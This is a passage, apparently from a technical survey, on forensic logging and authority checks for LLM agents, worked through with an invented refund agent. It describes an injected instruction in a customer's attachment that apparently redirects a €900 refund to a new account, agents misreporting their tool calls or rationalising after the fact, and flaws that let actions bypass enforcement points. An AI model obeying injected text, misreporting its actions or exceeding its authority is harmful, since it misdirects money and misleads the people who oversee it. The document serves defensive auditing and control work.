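One remedy from operating-system research is to split a long-running program into units and treat each output as depending only on inputs from the same unit. *After the Breach* (2024) calls this the traditional approach. Two such systems, BEEP and ProTracer, start a new unit each time the program's main loop repeats. *ProPatrol* (2018) notes that both need training runs and changes to the program's code, while a third system, MPI, relies on people to annotate the program's tasks by hand. BEEP also works best when each pass through the loop is independent of the last, which makes it a poor fit for an agent on a long task, where each step usually builds on the one before.

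An agent's harness can create similar boundaries by starting a new model session for each ticket. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* goes further and builds the context for every message from earlier messages selected as relevant. In its example, the eighth message depends only on the first and the seventh. The paper argues that a narrower context also helps the model focus. But a bad selection can leave out a fact the model needs. For the refund agent, that might be the note that a customer's account details were unverified.

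Matching values takes less work. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links an earlier output to a later argument only if the two share a web address, full file path, file name, unique identifier or hash, and the match is unique. This should produce few false edges, but it will miss any fact the model paraphrased and any value that occurred in two places. Bank account numbers are not on the list, so the refund company would have to add them and allow for different spacing.

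Another option is to prune the graph afterwards. *SherAgent* warns that rules for filtering out irrelevant dependencies may discard useful context, and that a search stalls wherever an entity or link is missing. Minos, published in July 2026, still has to limit what a search retrieves. It has a language-model agent count the events around a node before retrieving them, so that a node with many events does not overwhelm the search.

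A company can combine these methods by keeping the coarse edges, adding finer ones where it can, and marking how it obtained each. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their framework, where a path along which content could have flowed yields only a "candidate" link between a source and a claim.

### Recorded edges and guessed ones

A guess is a poor basis for a finding, even though someone reading an incomplete log can often guess a missing edge and may well be right. Yun and colleagues' experiment on agents' citations shows why. It used AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank with 11 tools, and tested three different models as the agent. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short account of the action and list the inputs it was relying on, using local labels such as in-3.

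The researchers took 96 saved runs, half of them from a condition in which an attacker could append an instruction to a document. They used a fixed rule to search each run for one action and one value, typically a payment's recipient, and found a suitable pair in 64 runs. They then asked Sonnet and Luna, the two models that read the logs, whether the value occurred in the user's genuine request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited.

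The answer to the third question is the overlap between two sets:

*J* = *H* ∩ *m*(*B*)

*H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* is the list of labels the agent cited, and *m* is the table that translates labels into records. If *H* or *B* is empty, the answer is empty, and if the agent left out the list, a reader can report that. Neither situation requires *m*, and together they accounted for 36 of the 64 cases. In the other 28, the agent had cited at least one label and the value appeared in at least one earlier record, but a reader couldn't connect the two without *m*.

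Without the table, Sonnet identified every record containing the value in all 64 cases, while Luna did so in 49. Sonnet still made the 26 unsupported assertions about citations described earlier, so its accuracy in finding the text did not prevent it from guessing.

A companion experiment on the same 64 actions suggests that a partly recorded edge can mislead readers more than a missing one. When the readers had only the tool log, both correctly declined in all 64 cases to say what the agent had cited. When they also had the agent's account and its labels, but not the table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28.

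With the table, the number of answers justified by the evidence, including correct refusals, rose from 38 to 49 out of 64 for Luna and from 26 to 49 for Sonnet. The 64 cases came from only 13 banking tasks. With each task weighted equally, the gains were about 14 percentage points for Luna and 32 for Sonnet, but the intervals were wide (0.3 to 30 points and 15 to 51 points, respectively). Almost all the improvement came from the 28 cases that needed the table. In the other 36, Luna's score fell from 31 to 28 and Sonnet's rose from 24 to 25.

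Two easier fixes did not work reliably. Replacing labels like in-3 with random strings, which might have discouraged guessing, cut Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Comparing the readers' answers would have missed the problem in 11 cases, where both made the same unsupported assertion and happened to be right.

Even with the table, each reader gave 15 answers out of 64 that the evidence did not justify. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors with or without the table, and when it lacked the table, it declined to answer in exactly the 28 cases that needed the table. Investigators would do well to use ordinary software for this kind of lookup.

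The study has some design weaknesses besides its narrow setting. The researchers added Sonnet after seeing Luna's results, and each reader answered only once per condition. In 17 cases, the agent Sonnet was reading about was another Claude model. The most important limit for an action graph is that the table shows which record the agent cited, but the agent may have cited a record that had no influence on its choice.

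The logging system therefore has to record each edge during the run and preserve it through every export, because a reader's later estimate can't replace it. *ContextWeaver* (2026) builds its graph by asking a language model how likely each step is to depend on each earlier one. This may be a reasonable way to choose what an agent should remember, which is what the system is for, but an investigator who used those edges as evidence would be relying on a model's guesses.

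Schrock's draft offers a test for edges that one party presents to another. The verifier accepts an edge only if the record at its start contains the hash of the record at its end. In his example, a policy permit for a wire transfer contains the hash of the human authorisation it was based on. If a record is missing, the verdict can be "missing evidence", but if someone claims an edge that the records do not support, the whole graph becomes "unverifiable".

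Refund B could pass this test. The payment record could contain the hash of Lee's approval, and the approval could contain the hash of the escalation request, so both edges would be sound. But the escalation request would still name the card, and the money would still have gone to the new account. To catch the mismatch, someone has to compare the contents of the escalation request and the payment record.

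## What the agent knew at the moment of a decision

The backward search found refund B's account number in only one part of the model's input, the customer's attachment. That result is only as reliable as the list of what the input contained. The word "knew" is also ambiguous. It can refer to four different facts, and a company may be able to prove one of them without the others.

### Four meanings of "knew"

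| The information was | Meaning | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| available | The agent could have read it | A dated copy of the file or database, and the agent's access rights at the time |
| in the input | The harness put it in the text the model received | A context snapshot, the record of the exact input for one decision |
| influential | The output would have been different without it | No log; at best an inference or an experiment |
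| cited | The agent said it relied on it | The agent's stored output |

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate availability from input in a tutorial that also uses a refund agent as its example. They write the agent's state at round *r* as

*S*ᵣ = (*G*, *C*ᵣ, *M*ᵣ, Tools*ᵣ*, *E*ᵣ)

where *G* is the user's goal, *C* the conversation so far, *M* memory and retrieved material, Tools the tools on offer, and *E* the environment, including databases and the clock. The harness selects the model's input, or context, from this state. Proof that the company's policy database held version 8 is therefore proof about *E*, and the model may never have received a word of it.

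Influence is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a log contains only what did happen. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a database failure and decides to check a component called the listener. It might do this because it is working through the system layer by layer, or, in another run, because it noticed "TNS" in the error message. The tool calls and saved state are identical in both runs, so they don't show whether the error message prompted the check. The model's text may not include a reason, and any reason it does include may have been made up afterwards.

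A distinctive string like refund B's account number can support a strong inference about where it came from, but not about why the model chose that account over the card.

An agent's citations are easy to record, as long as the log also keeps the table that matches the agent's labels to sources, but they show only what the agent said it used.

### Refunds A and B

If the agent had a tool for reading policies, it could have read version 8 of the refund policy from 10:02:00. Version 8 was in the model's input for refund A only if the harness inserted it, or the agent fetched it, before the model call that produced the payment request. The company's log records the time of the payment, 10:02:40, but not of that call. A call at 10:01:50 could not have included version 8, and a slow check or a queue could explain the fifty seconds between the call and the payment. Even a call after 10:02:00 could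 have included the old rules if the harness loads the policy only once, at the start of a session.

A context snapshot would show whether the model had received the new approval rule. If the snapshot contained only version 7, the harness had failed to pass on the change. If it contained the new rule, the model had requested the payment despite it. The company would need a different fix in each case. Neither finding determines whether refund A was permitted, since the enforcement point should apply the current policy whatever the model's context contained.

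For refund B, the input at 10:06:30 may have been quite different from the input at 10:00, when the agent read the attachment. The harness may have kept the attachment in full, or replaced it with a summary that preserved the account number but omitted that nobody had verified it. It may also have removed the attachment, and the agent then reopened it or found the number in its memory. The payment would look the same in every case. With snapshots from 10:04 and 10:06:30, an investigator could tell these cases apart and see what had changed in the input between the escalation, which named the card, and the payment, which did not.

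### What a context snapshot must hold

To answer questions like these, a snapshot needs:

- the assembled prompt, meaning the full text in the order the model received it, with the source of each part
- the retrieved documents, with their versions and the passages that the harness included
- any text from memory, with the time and the author of each entry
- the description of every tool on offer, since the model chooses tools by reading these descriptions
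- the exact versions of the model and the harness
- the settings sent to the model's provider, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words
- each point at which the harness summarised or removed earlier material, with the summary and whatever it replaced

The log should record the settings the harness actually sent. Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 saved runs of agents working on invented financial cases in *Replayable Financial Agents*. For Anthropic's models, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, but the software had left temperature out of its requests, so the provider's default applied. The software had also rewritten some of the logs and put empty lists where the tools' outputs should have been. When it could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in a default such as "quarantine" and did not record the substitution in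 the logs.

Khatchadourian discloses all of this, and there is no reason to think commercial harnesses are free of similar faults. A snapshot is therefore much more useful if the company also keeps the model's raw output and the harness's interpretation of it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging both, along with the tool result and the change in the agent's state, because the final answer often doesn't show where a difference arose.

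### Full copies or a journal

The obvious way to keep snapshots is to save the whole input at every model call, but this gets expensive. Suppose a task takes 200 calls, and the input has 20,000 tokens at the first call and 500 more at each call after that. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Full copies would come to

20,000 + 20,500 + … + 119,500 = 13,950,000 tokens

Almost all of this is repetition. If the company stores each piece of text once, it needs only

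20,000 + 199 × 500 = 119,500 tokens

which is about 117 times less.

In an event journal, the harness stores each new piece of text once, under its hash. For every model call, it adds an ordered list of the hashes of the pieces used and a hash of the complete input. These lists take up far less space than the text. To rebuild an input, an investigator fetches the pieces, joins them the way the version of the harness that made the call did, and checks that the result has the recorded hash. If it doesn't, either a piece is wrong or the harness assembled the input differently.

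In the example above, the last input contains everything, so a company could keep that one and discard the rest. This stops working once the harness summarises or deletes something. A summary is new text that later calls refer to instead of the originals, so the company has to keep both. A journal is also more fragile than full copies, because if the company loses the opening 20,000 tokens, it can no longer rebuild any of the 200 inputs. A sensible compromise would be to keep a journal for the whole run and a full copy of the input for each call that leads to a payment.

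Some designs store only the hashes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a ledger of interactions between agents that does this for privacy, which is a real concern when prompts are full of customers' details. If the refund company had kept only the attachment's hash, an investigator who obtained a file from the customer could check whether it was identical to the attachment. Without a file to compare, the investigator could not search for an account number, look for a hidden instruction, or tell whether the document was an invoice or a photo. Comparing two different hashes also wouldn't reveal whether somebody had changed the bank account or added a space, which is why Khatchadourian recommends keeping the content too.

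### What OpenClaw left on disk

The best evidence on what survives in practice comes from *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a Linux virtual machine, carried out a series of known actions, and imaged the disk after each one. They compared consecutive images to see which files an action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the operating system's own activity, read OpenClaw's source code to help interpret the files, and checked what they recovered against what they had typed in.

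A great deal was recoverable from OpenClaw, which keeps a transcript of each session containing the user's messages, the model's replies, and every tool call, linked to its result by a shared identifier. The transcript also marks changes of model and the places where the program summarised its context. Deleting a session only renames its file. Old configurations survive as backups, so an investigator can often estimate which settings applied on a given day. By contrast, an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, recovered no structured records of tool calls.

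OpenClaw does not store the assembled context, the text it sends to the model, so an investigator has to approximate it from other files. One structure lists the workspace files that the program inserted into the prompt and the number of characters from each, but it may be absent or reflect only the latest state. The transcript includes what the agent read and wrote through its own tools, and Gruber and Hilgert could use this to recover earlier versions of its memory files. The transcript would not contain any changes the user had made to those files by hand.

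OpenClaw's files are better evidence of what was available to the agent than of what was in the model's input. For example, the agent has a standing instruction to read the two most recent daily memory files at the start of a session. The existence of those files on disk does not show that the agent read them, but a recorded read call with its result is much stronger evidence.

The session files also lacked the full tool descriptions the model received, though they sometimes listed the tools' names and the lengths of their descriptions. The program's runtime logs listed the available tools, but an investigator could match those lists to a session only by timing. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when its logger starts up, so an investigator who arrives two days after an incident may find that the logs from it are gone.

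The only part of the model's reasoning that survived was what the provider had returned. For current flagship models such as Claude and Gemini, the provider returns a summary and an encrypted block that the investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but the provider decides what they include.

The study tested one version of OpenClaw, which was changing rapidly at the time, on one operating system. It did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, where the assembled context might have been visible for a while. Still, the test used real software with known inputs, and it failed to recover the assembled context, which is what an investigator most needs.

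### The Agent Execution Record

Vispute and Kadam, of Oracle's cloud division, want agents to record more as they work, using an Agent Execution Record (AER) with five files for each task. The envelope file records what triggered the run, the versions of the agent, model and prompt, the chain of delegated authority, and the retrieved context. Another file holds each version of the agent's plan, with the step that led to any revision. In the steps file, the agent attaches its intent, observation and inference to its tool calls. The verdict file contains the conclusion, the steps that support it, a confidence score and the explanations that the agent rejected. The remaining file holds details such as duration and cost.

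In the database example, the agent finds in its second step that the listener on one machine is down. It infers that this explains the failed connections but not their root cause, so it writes a new plan and eventually concludes that the machine ran out of memory. An analyst could search thousands of such records for cases where agents changed their plans, without interpreting free text.

The AER only partly establishes what the model received. Vispute and Kadam rightly aim to record what entered the context window rather than what the agent could have looked up, but the `context_snapshot` in their example holds only a search query, three document identifiers and a count of 2,840 tokens. It has no document text or versions, so if somebody edits one of those documents the following week, an investigator cannot recover from the record what the model read. The agent's software also writes the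 envelope only once, at the start, so the snapshot omits anything added to the input in later steps.

The agent itself writes the intent, observation and inference fields, and Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that these may be rationalisations. They therefore add a capture layer of three interceptors that the agent does not control. One wraps each tool server and logs every request and response, the second logs each shell command before it runs, and the third watches for file changes. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the session, a separate program compares them with the agent's record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which falls if the agent left out a call, invented one or misreported its inputs. In one case from their deployment, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn.

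This is a good check on what the agent did, but none of the interceptors captures the model's input. They log a tool's response as it leaves the tool, and the harness may shorten or summarise that response before the model receives it. The refund company could use such a layer to prove that its agent opened the attachment at 10:00, but it would still not know whether the attachment was in the model's input at 10:06:30.

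There is also almost no evidence yet of how well AERs work. Vispute and Kadam describe an evaluation that would replay 50 incidents, measure storage for 100 investigations and have experts rate the stated intents in 50 steps, but they report no results. Their only figures come from a stylised ten-step task, for which they estimate 25 to 130 kilobytes for an AER and about 560 for a series of cumulative checkpoints. The two formats hold different information, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

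### Running the model again

An investigator who has the complete input can run the model again and see what it does. Khatchadourian describes two ways to do this. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and may get different results if the data has changed. In a controlled replay, the investigator supplies the recorded results. Vispute and Kadam propose controlled replay, which they call "mock replay", for testing a new model on old cases. However, the agent may make a tool call that it did not make originally, and the log will have no result for that call.

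Even a single model call may produce a different output when repeated. At each step the model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token using a pseudo-random number. Someone who has recorded the seed, the starting point for those numbers, can repeat the same draws. At a temperature of zero the software normally takes the highest-scoring token, so chance should play no part.

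In practice, a model's output can still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

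The cause is rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything after that token may change too. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

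One study tested four models on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, with the models always choosing the top-scoring token. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit removed nearly all the variation. The effect is erratic. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's answer changed at token 58 when the server ran the prompt in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

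*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences hardly affect tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, and matter most between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model gave the card and the new account each a probability near 0.5, an investigator's rerun may fail to reproduce the decision on refund B.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with ones whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, even an improved version of these routines raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. But a company that buys access to a model from a provider usually can't choose the routines, and the provider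 may update the model or its servers.

Zhou is more optimistic about replay and proposes using it to verify that an agent ran the model it declared. He cites earlier research in which repeated runs with fixed settings matched on more than 98% of tokens. But in his own tests of nine models from seven providers, average character-level agreement between repeated runs ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 down to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. For prose, he suggests accepting a replay if agreement reaches 0.10. Yet he reports average agreement of 0.114 between models from different providers, so a typical answer from the wrong model would pass. He then combines four measures of similarity, partly because no single threshold works well. This kind of replay also needs an authentic input, so in Zhou's design the sender signs a hash of the input before the agent can change it.

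Exact wording matters less to an investigator than whether the agent would take the same action. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. The temperature was 1.0, so sampling as well as rounding could change the output. The sequence of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the arguments passed to the tools scored only 0.69. Most of that variation was harmless, such as a differently worded search. For refund B, however, the argument matters because it determines where the €900 goes, and any run that pays it uses the same tool.

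An agent can also reach the same decision each time but act differently. In one of Khatchadourian's set-ups, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three trials, but called the tool for escalating to a human in only one. Three matching reruns are also weak evidence that a decision is stable. If a model makes one choice 90% of the time, three independent runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43%.

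Reruns can still provide evidence about influence if the investigator changes the input deliberately. For refund B, the investigator could keep the account number in the attachment but remove any instruction to pay into that account. Deleting the whole attachment would be uninformative because it would remove the number too. If the company had run the model itself with batch-independent routines and recorded the seed, the investigator could first reproduce the original request exactly, then remove only the instruction and see whether the destination reverted to the card. With a hosted model, the investigator would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each produced the new account. A large difference would establish that the instruction makes such a payment more likely, but not that it changed the decision at 10:06:30.

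## What the agent could do, was allowed to do and was forbidden to do

Whatever led the refund agent to choose the new bank account, other software had to accept its request and send the €900. An investigator who asks whether the agent "could" do this may be asking whether the payment system would accept the request or whether somebody had authorized the agent to make it. For refund C the answers seem to differ, because the payment went through after Okafor had revoked the grant.

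### Reach, permission, authority and constraint

An agent's technical reach is every action it could complete if it tried, given its tools, credentials and any flaws in the systems around it. A permission is an entry in an access-control system that lets an account perform an operation. Delegated authority is the authority an agent has received, through the delegation chain, from people entitled to grant it. A constraint is a rule that forbids an action or sets a condition on it, and it applies even when the agent has a valid grant.

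The refund agent's position at 10:04 shows how far apart these can be. The €5,000 ceiling is a new detail of the invented example.

| | Refund agent at 10:04 |
|---|---|
| Technical reach | The payment system accepts any refund up to €5,000 from `svc-refunds` |
| Permission | `svc-refunds` may use the refund operation |
| Delegated authority | Okafor's grant G1 covers refunds up to €500 |
| Constraint | Policy version 8 requires approval above €200 |

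The permission doesn't specify an amount, because access-control lists usually name operations rather than individual payments. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that identity systems can therefore determine who may use a resource but not whether a particular refund should go ahead. The paper applies this to every identity-based system, which seems too strong, because "zero-trust" systems continuously check the context of a request as well as who made it, as *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) points out.

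### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is whatever every grant in its delegation chain allows and the policy in force also allows. Let *D*ᵢ(*t*) be the set of actions that the *i*-th grant covers at time *t*. This set is empty if the grant has expired or somebody has revoked it. Let *P*(*t*) be the set of actions that the policy lets the agent take without further approval. Then

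*E*(*t*) = *D*₁(*t*) ∩ *D*₂(*t*) ∩ … ∩ *D*ₙ(*t*) ∩ *P*(*t*)

Suppose the company authorised Okafor to pay refunds of up to €2,000. At 10:01 the agent could pay up to €500, the lower of the €2,000 and €500 limits. If version 8 covers existing grants, this fell to €200 at 10:02:00. At 10:07:00 Okafor revoked G1. Unless the agent held another grant, it then had no authority to pay refunds, so refund C was outside its authority even though €150 is below every limit.

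An intersection also becomes empty if a grant higher up the chain ends. If the company had withdrawn Okafor's own authority, G1 would have given the agent no authority, even though nobody had changed it. A record of G1 alone therefore cannot establish that the agent had authority.

Adding a set to an intersection can never enlarge it, so Lee's approval of refund B cannot extend the agent's authority by joining its existing chain. The approval has to start a second chain, from the company through Lee to this one refund. An agent with several chains may act under any of them but may not add them together, so two grants of €500 do not cover a refund of €900. Zhou has a similar rule for agents that pool their credentials, under which the group can access only what its members could access separately. Preventing an agent from splitting €900 into two payments of €450 requires a constraint on totals,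 because neither rule prevents it.

The agent was allowed to pay up to €200 on its own, but the payment system would accept up to €5,000. Only the enforcement point could stop the agent from paying an amount between those limits.

### Reach that no list contains

A list of grants shows only what somebody decided to let the agent do, so it omits abilities the agent has by accident. For example, the refund tool might ignore its limit when a request gives the amount in another currency, or `svc-refunds` might be able to open the payroll files because another program that uses the same account once needed them. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues many sources of such unintended access in systems built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They include tools that escape their isolation, stolen credentials, and file paths that lead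 outside the intended folder.

A complete snapshot of grants can show that nobody authorised the agent to read the payroll files. An investigator who ruled the agent out on that basis would make a serious mistake, because the agent may have been able to read them without authorisation.

The company can narrow the gap by recording every credential that the agent's software could use, what each one gives access to, and who else uses it. It can also keep dated results of tests in which someone tried forbidden actions. A successful attempt proves that the action was possible, but after a failed one, the action may still be possible by a route that nobody tried. After an incident, the best evidence of what the agent could do is often an action in another system's log that no listed permission explains. If the credential is shared, the investigator still has to show that the agent took the action.

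Fatmi accepts that an enforcement point guarantees nothing if some route to a tool bypasses it. In his tests, the software that ran the tools rejected all 10,000 direct calls because they lacked the signed permit it required. The design is sensible, but Fatmi chose the attacks and built the software they targeted, so the tests could not cover a flaw he had not thought of.

### The capability-state snapshot

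A capability-state snapshot records what the agent could do, was allowed to do and was forbidden to do at one moment, including what the company knows about the agent's reach. The right-hand column below is the snapshot for 10:04, when the agent asked for refund B.

| Field | What it must contain | Refund agent at 10:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The time and the clock that supplied it | 10:04:00, enforcement point's clock |
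| Agent | Session, model version, harness version | The refund agent's session and versions |
| Tools | Each tool's version and permissions, with a hash of its code or description | Read ticket, read attachment, look up card, issue refund |
| Credentials | What each one opens and who shares it | `svc-refunds`, shared with a nightly accounting program |
| Grants | Issuer, scope, period and status of every grant in the chain, with the time of the status check | Company to Okafor, up to €2,000; Okafor to agent (G1), up to €500; both valid at 10:04 |
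| Approvers | Who may authorise more, and how much | Lee, up to €1,000 |
| Policy in force | Version, starting time, and the grants it covers | Version 8, from 10:02:00, approval above €200; coverage of earlier grants not stated |
| Policy loaded | The version that the enforcement point is using | Version 8 |
| Enforcement mode | Whether the enforcement point blocks actions or only records its decisions | Blocking |
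| Counters | Running totals that any limit depends on | €480 refunded today |

The log must also record the enforcement mode, which is easy to forget. Fatmi's design has a "shadow mode", in which the enforcement point records its decisions but does not enforce them. If the log omitted the mode, an investigator who found a denial followed by a successful payment might wrongly conclude that the agent had bypassed the control.

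The snapshot shows why refund B needed escalation. The agent's only chain covered refunds up to €500, so the agent had no authority from Okafor to pay €900. Version 8 also required approval for anything above €200. The snapshot does not show whether version 8 covered earlier grants such as G1, but refund B exceeded the €500 limit and needed escalation either way. The agent could escalate to Lee, who could authorise up to €1,000. The payment system would not have blocked the refund, because €900 was well under its own ceiling.

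For refund A, which was within G1's limit, the missing information about version 8's coverage leaves the finding undecidable unless another record supplies it.

The company should take a full snapshot when a session starts and another whenever anything recorded in the snapshot changes. With only the 10:00 snapshot, an investigator would see version 7 and a valid G1 for all three refunds.

As well as recording changes, the company needs a snapshot at every consequential action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider, because some changes happen without anyone announcing them. Hou and colleagues' catalogue includes tools whose developers add malicious code after users have approved them, revoked credentials that keep working after an update, and manual configuration changes that gradually move a system away from its intended settings. When a snapshot matches the previous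 one, as most will, the log needs only its hash and the current counters, provided the company keeps the full text somewhere.

### Certificates for a set of tools

A company can go further and make an agent's access depend on its tools staying the same. In March 2026 Zhou proposed the capability-bound certificate, a signed document that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its complete list of tools. He wanted to address cases where an agent certified to write code and run tests later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's credentials would remain valid under ordinary identity systems, because they identify the agent and not its tools.

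When the agent requests access, a verifier checks the signatures on the agent's certificate back to a trusted issuer. It hashes the agent's current tools and compares the result with the certificate. If any tool has been added, removed or altered, it refuses access until somebody authorises the new set. The verifier also checks the certificate's limits and whether anyone has revoked it. If an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's limits must be no broader than the agent's, and its certificate must allow less further delegation.

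Zhou measured the added time on an Apple M2 computer. The whole procedure added about 0.62 milliseconds to a tool call, including 0.097 milliseconds to check the chain of certificates and 0.448 milliseconds to write the ledger entry. He puts an ordinary call at 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the procedure adds between 0.1% and 1.2%. The total includes comparing the two hashes but apparently not computing the new one, which took about another 0.05 milliseconds for 100 tools. Even so, the delay is a poor reason to reject the idea, though these are one author's measurements of his own prototype.

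The certificate's weak point is closed-source tools. A verifier can hash the source code of an open tool, but for a closed one Zhou hashes only the public description (its name, version and request format). A supplier could change the code without changing the description, and the certificate would still match. Hou and colleagues include this danger in their catalogue.

The certificate is also designed to be unaffected by changes in the model's input. If the customer's attachment contained an injected instruction, the agent's tools stayed the same, so its certificate would have been valid for refund B.

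### Three versions of the same rule

When people say that an agent "was under" a rule, they may mean the policy in force, the policy that the enforcement point applied, or the instruction that the model received. These may differ at any moment, perhaps only because a change takes time to spread. The policy store's history shows which version was in force, the decision record shows which one the enforcement point applied, and the context snapshot shows what the model had in its input.

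Refund A could have gone wrong in several ways. If the enforcement point applied version 7 at 10:02:40, the company had a distribution problem. If it applied version 8 and still allowed €480 without approval, then either version 8 did not cover G1 or the program that implements it contains an error. The written policy and the faulty program may both be labelled "8", so a version number alone cannot reveal such an error. The company should therefore keep the program as well as the written policy.

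An instruction to the model is the weakest of the three. Writing "Do not refund more than €500" in a prompt does not change what the agent is technically able to do. An investigator who finds that sentence can establish what the company told the model, but not that anything would have stopped a larger payment.

### Faramesh's decision records

Faramesh, the enforcement point that Fatmi designed, records each decision so that someone can check it without running the model again. When an agent proposes an action, Faramesh first converts the request to a standard form and drops the agent's explanations. For example, "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool requests for the same deployment all become the same set of fields for the operation, the resource and the parameters. Faramesh then applies the policy to the standardised action and the relevant state, such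 as earlier spending and approvals, and returns permit, defer or deny. "Defer" means that the action must wait for something, usually a person's approval.

The record of a decision is

*r* = (number, *h*(*A*), *v*(*P*), *h*(*S*), *d*, time, previous hash)

where *h*(*A*) is the hash of the standardised action, *v*(*P*) the policy version, *h*(*S*) the hash of the state and *d* the decision. The last item is the hash of the record before it.

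Fatmi requires the decision to be a fixed function of *A*, *P* and *S*, with no model involved, so an investigator who reruns it with the same inputs should get the same decision. The investigator can also change one input to see what the decision would have been. In Fatmi's sample trace, the policy defers an email, a replay with the same inputs defers it again, and a replay under a stricter policy denies it. For refund A, the recorded policy version would show whether the enforcement point applied version 7 or 8, and a replay under the other version would show whether the decision would have changed.

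A Faramesh permit is valid only for the action whose hash it contains. If the refund company had used this system and included the destination in the standardised parameters, Lee's approval would have led to a permit for a payment to the card. The payment to the new account would have had a different hash, so the payment software should have refused it.

A Faramesh record contains only hashes of the action and the state, so a company can't replay a decision from the record alone. To check a refund against a €200 threshold, for example, it needs the original amount. The company must therefore store the originals too, along with every old version of the policy and of the program that evaluates it. Fatmi writes that replay needs no data beyond the record itself, but elsewhere he explains that it has to look up the originals. The log also doesn't show whether a permitted action was carried out.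 If Faramesh permitted a refund, the company needs the payment system's log to establish that the money left.

A denial is also ambiguous. If Faramesh cannot reach its policy or state, it refuses the action, which is the safe choice. But an investigator who reads "deny" cannot tell from that word alone whether a rule forbade the refund or a database was down.

Fatmi took his measurements on one Apple M1 workstation, using artificial requests. Half the decisions took under 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took under 9.61. In a separate experiment, he replayed old actions under a tighter policy and found that some previously permitted actions were denied, but he does not report how many. Nobody seems to have tested whether an outside investigator could reach correct findings from these records.

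### Rules that resist replay

Replay works best for a rule like "refunds above €200 need approval", where the action contains nearly all the information needed to check it. A quota is harder to replay because the result depends on earlier actions. If the company allowed the agent €1,000 of refunds a day, an investigator checking refund C would need to know how much the agent had already paid, whether refund B counted towards the total after Lee approved it, and whether any earlier payment had failed or been returned. Faramesh treats such totals as part of the state, so replay is possible if the company stored the counter's actual value.

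Even then, every decision may replay correctly while the agent exceeds its quota. Suppose it has spent €500 of its €1,000 daily quota when two requests for €300 arrive together. The enforcement point reads €500 for both, calculates €800 for both, and permits both. The day's total is then €1,100, although each record is accurate and each replay returns "permit". Faramesh updates its totals only after giving permission, and Fatmi concedes that eliminating these races would require locking the shared state. An investigator must therefore add up the payments as well as replay the decisions.

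Rules about meaning are hard to check by replay for a different reason. A company may let an agent email customers about their orders but forbid advertising. Both kinds of email can use the same tool with the same kinds of fields, and Fatmi states that his system does not judge intent or meaning. Someone could add a field for the email's purpose, with the value "order update", but replay would reproduce the decision exactly even if that label were wrong.

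A person, the agent itself or a second model has to make the judgement about meaning. A second model may give a different answer when run again, so the log should store the judgement, its source and the text judged. An investigator can then reread the email, which tests the label better than replaying the rule does.

### Fresh state or a stored snapshot

In *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, Fernandez (2026) wants the system to work out an agent's authority again from current information immediately before every action that changes something, rather than rely on any earlier finding. In his example, a system handling a bank transfer checks the recipient's account, the transaction limit and the risk, and finds everything in order. Someone then flags the account before the money moves, but the system relies on its first check and pays.

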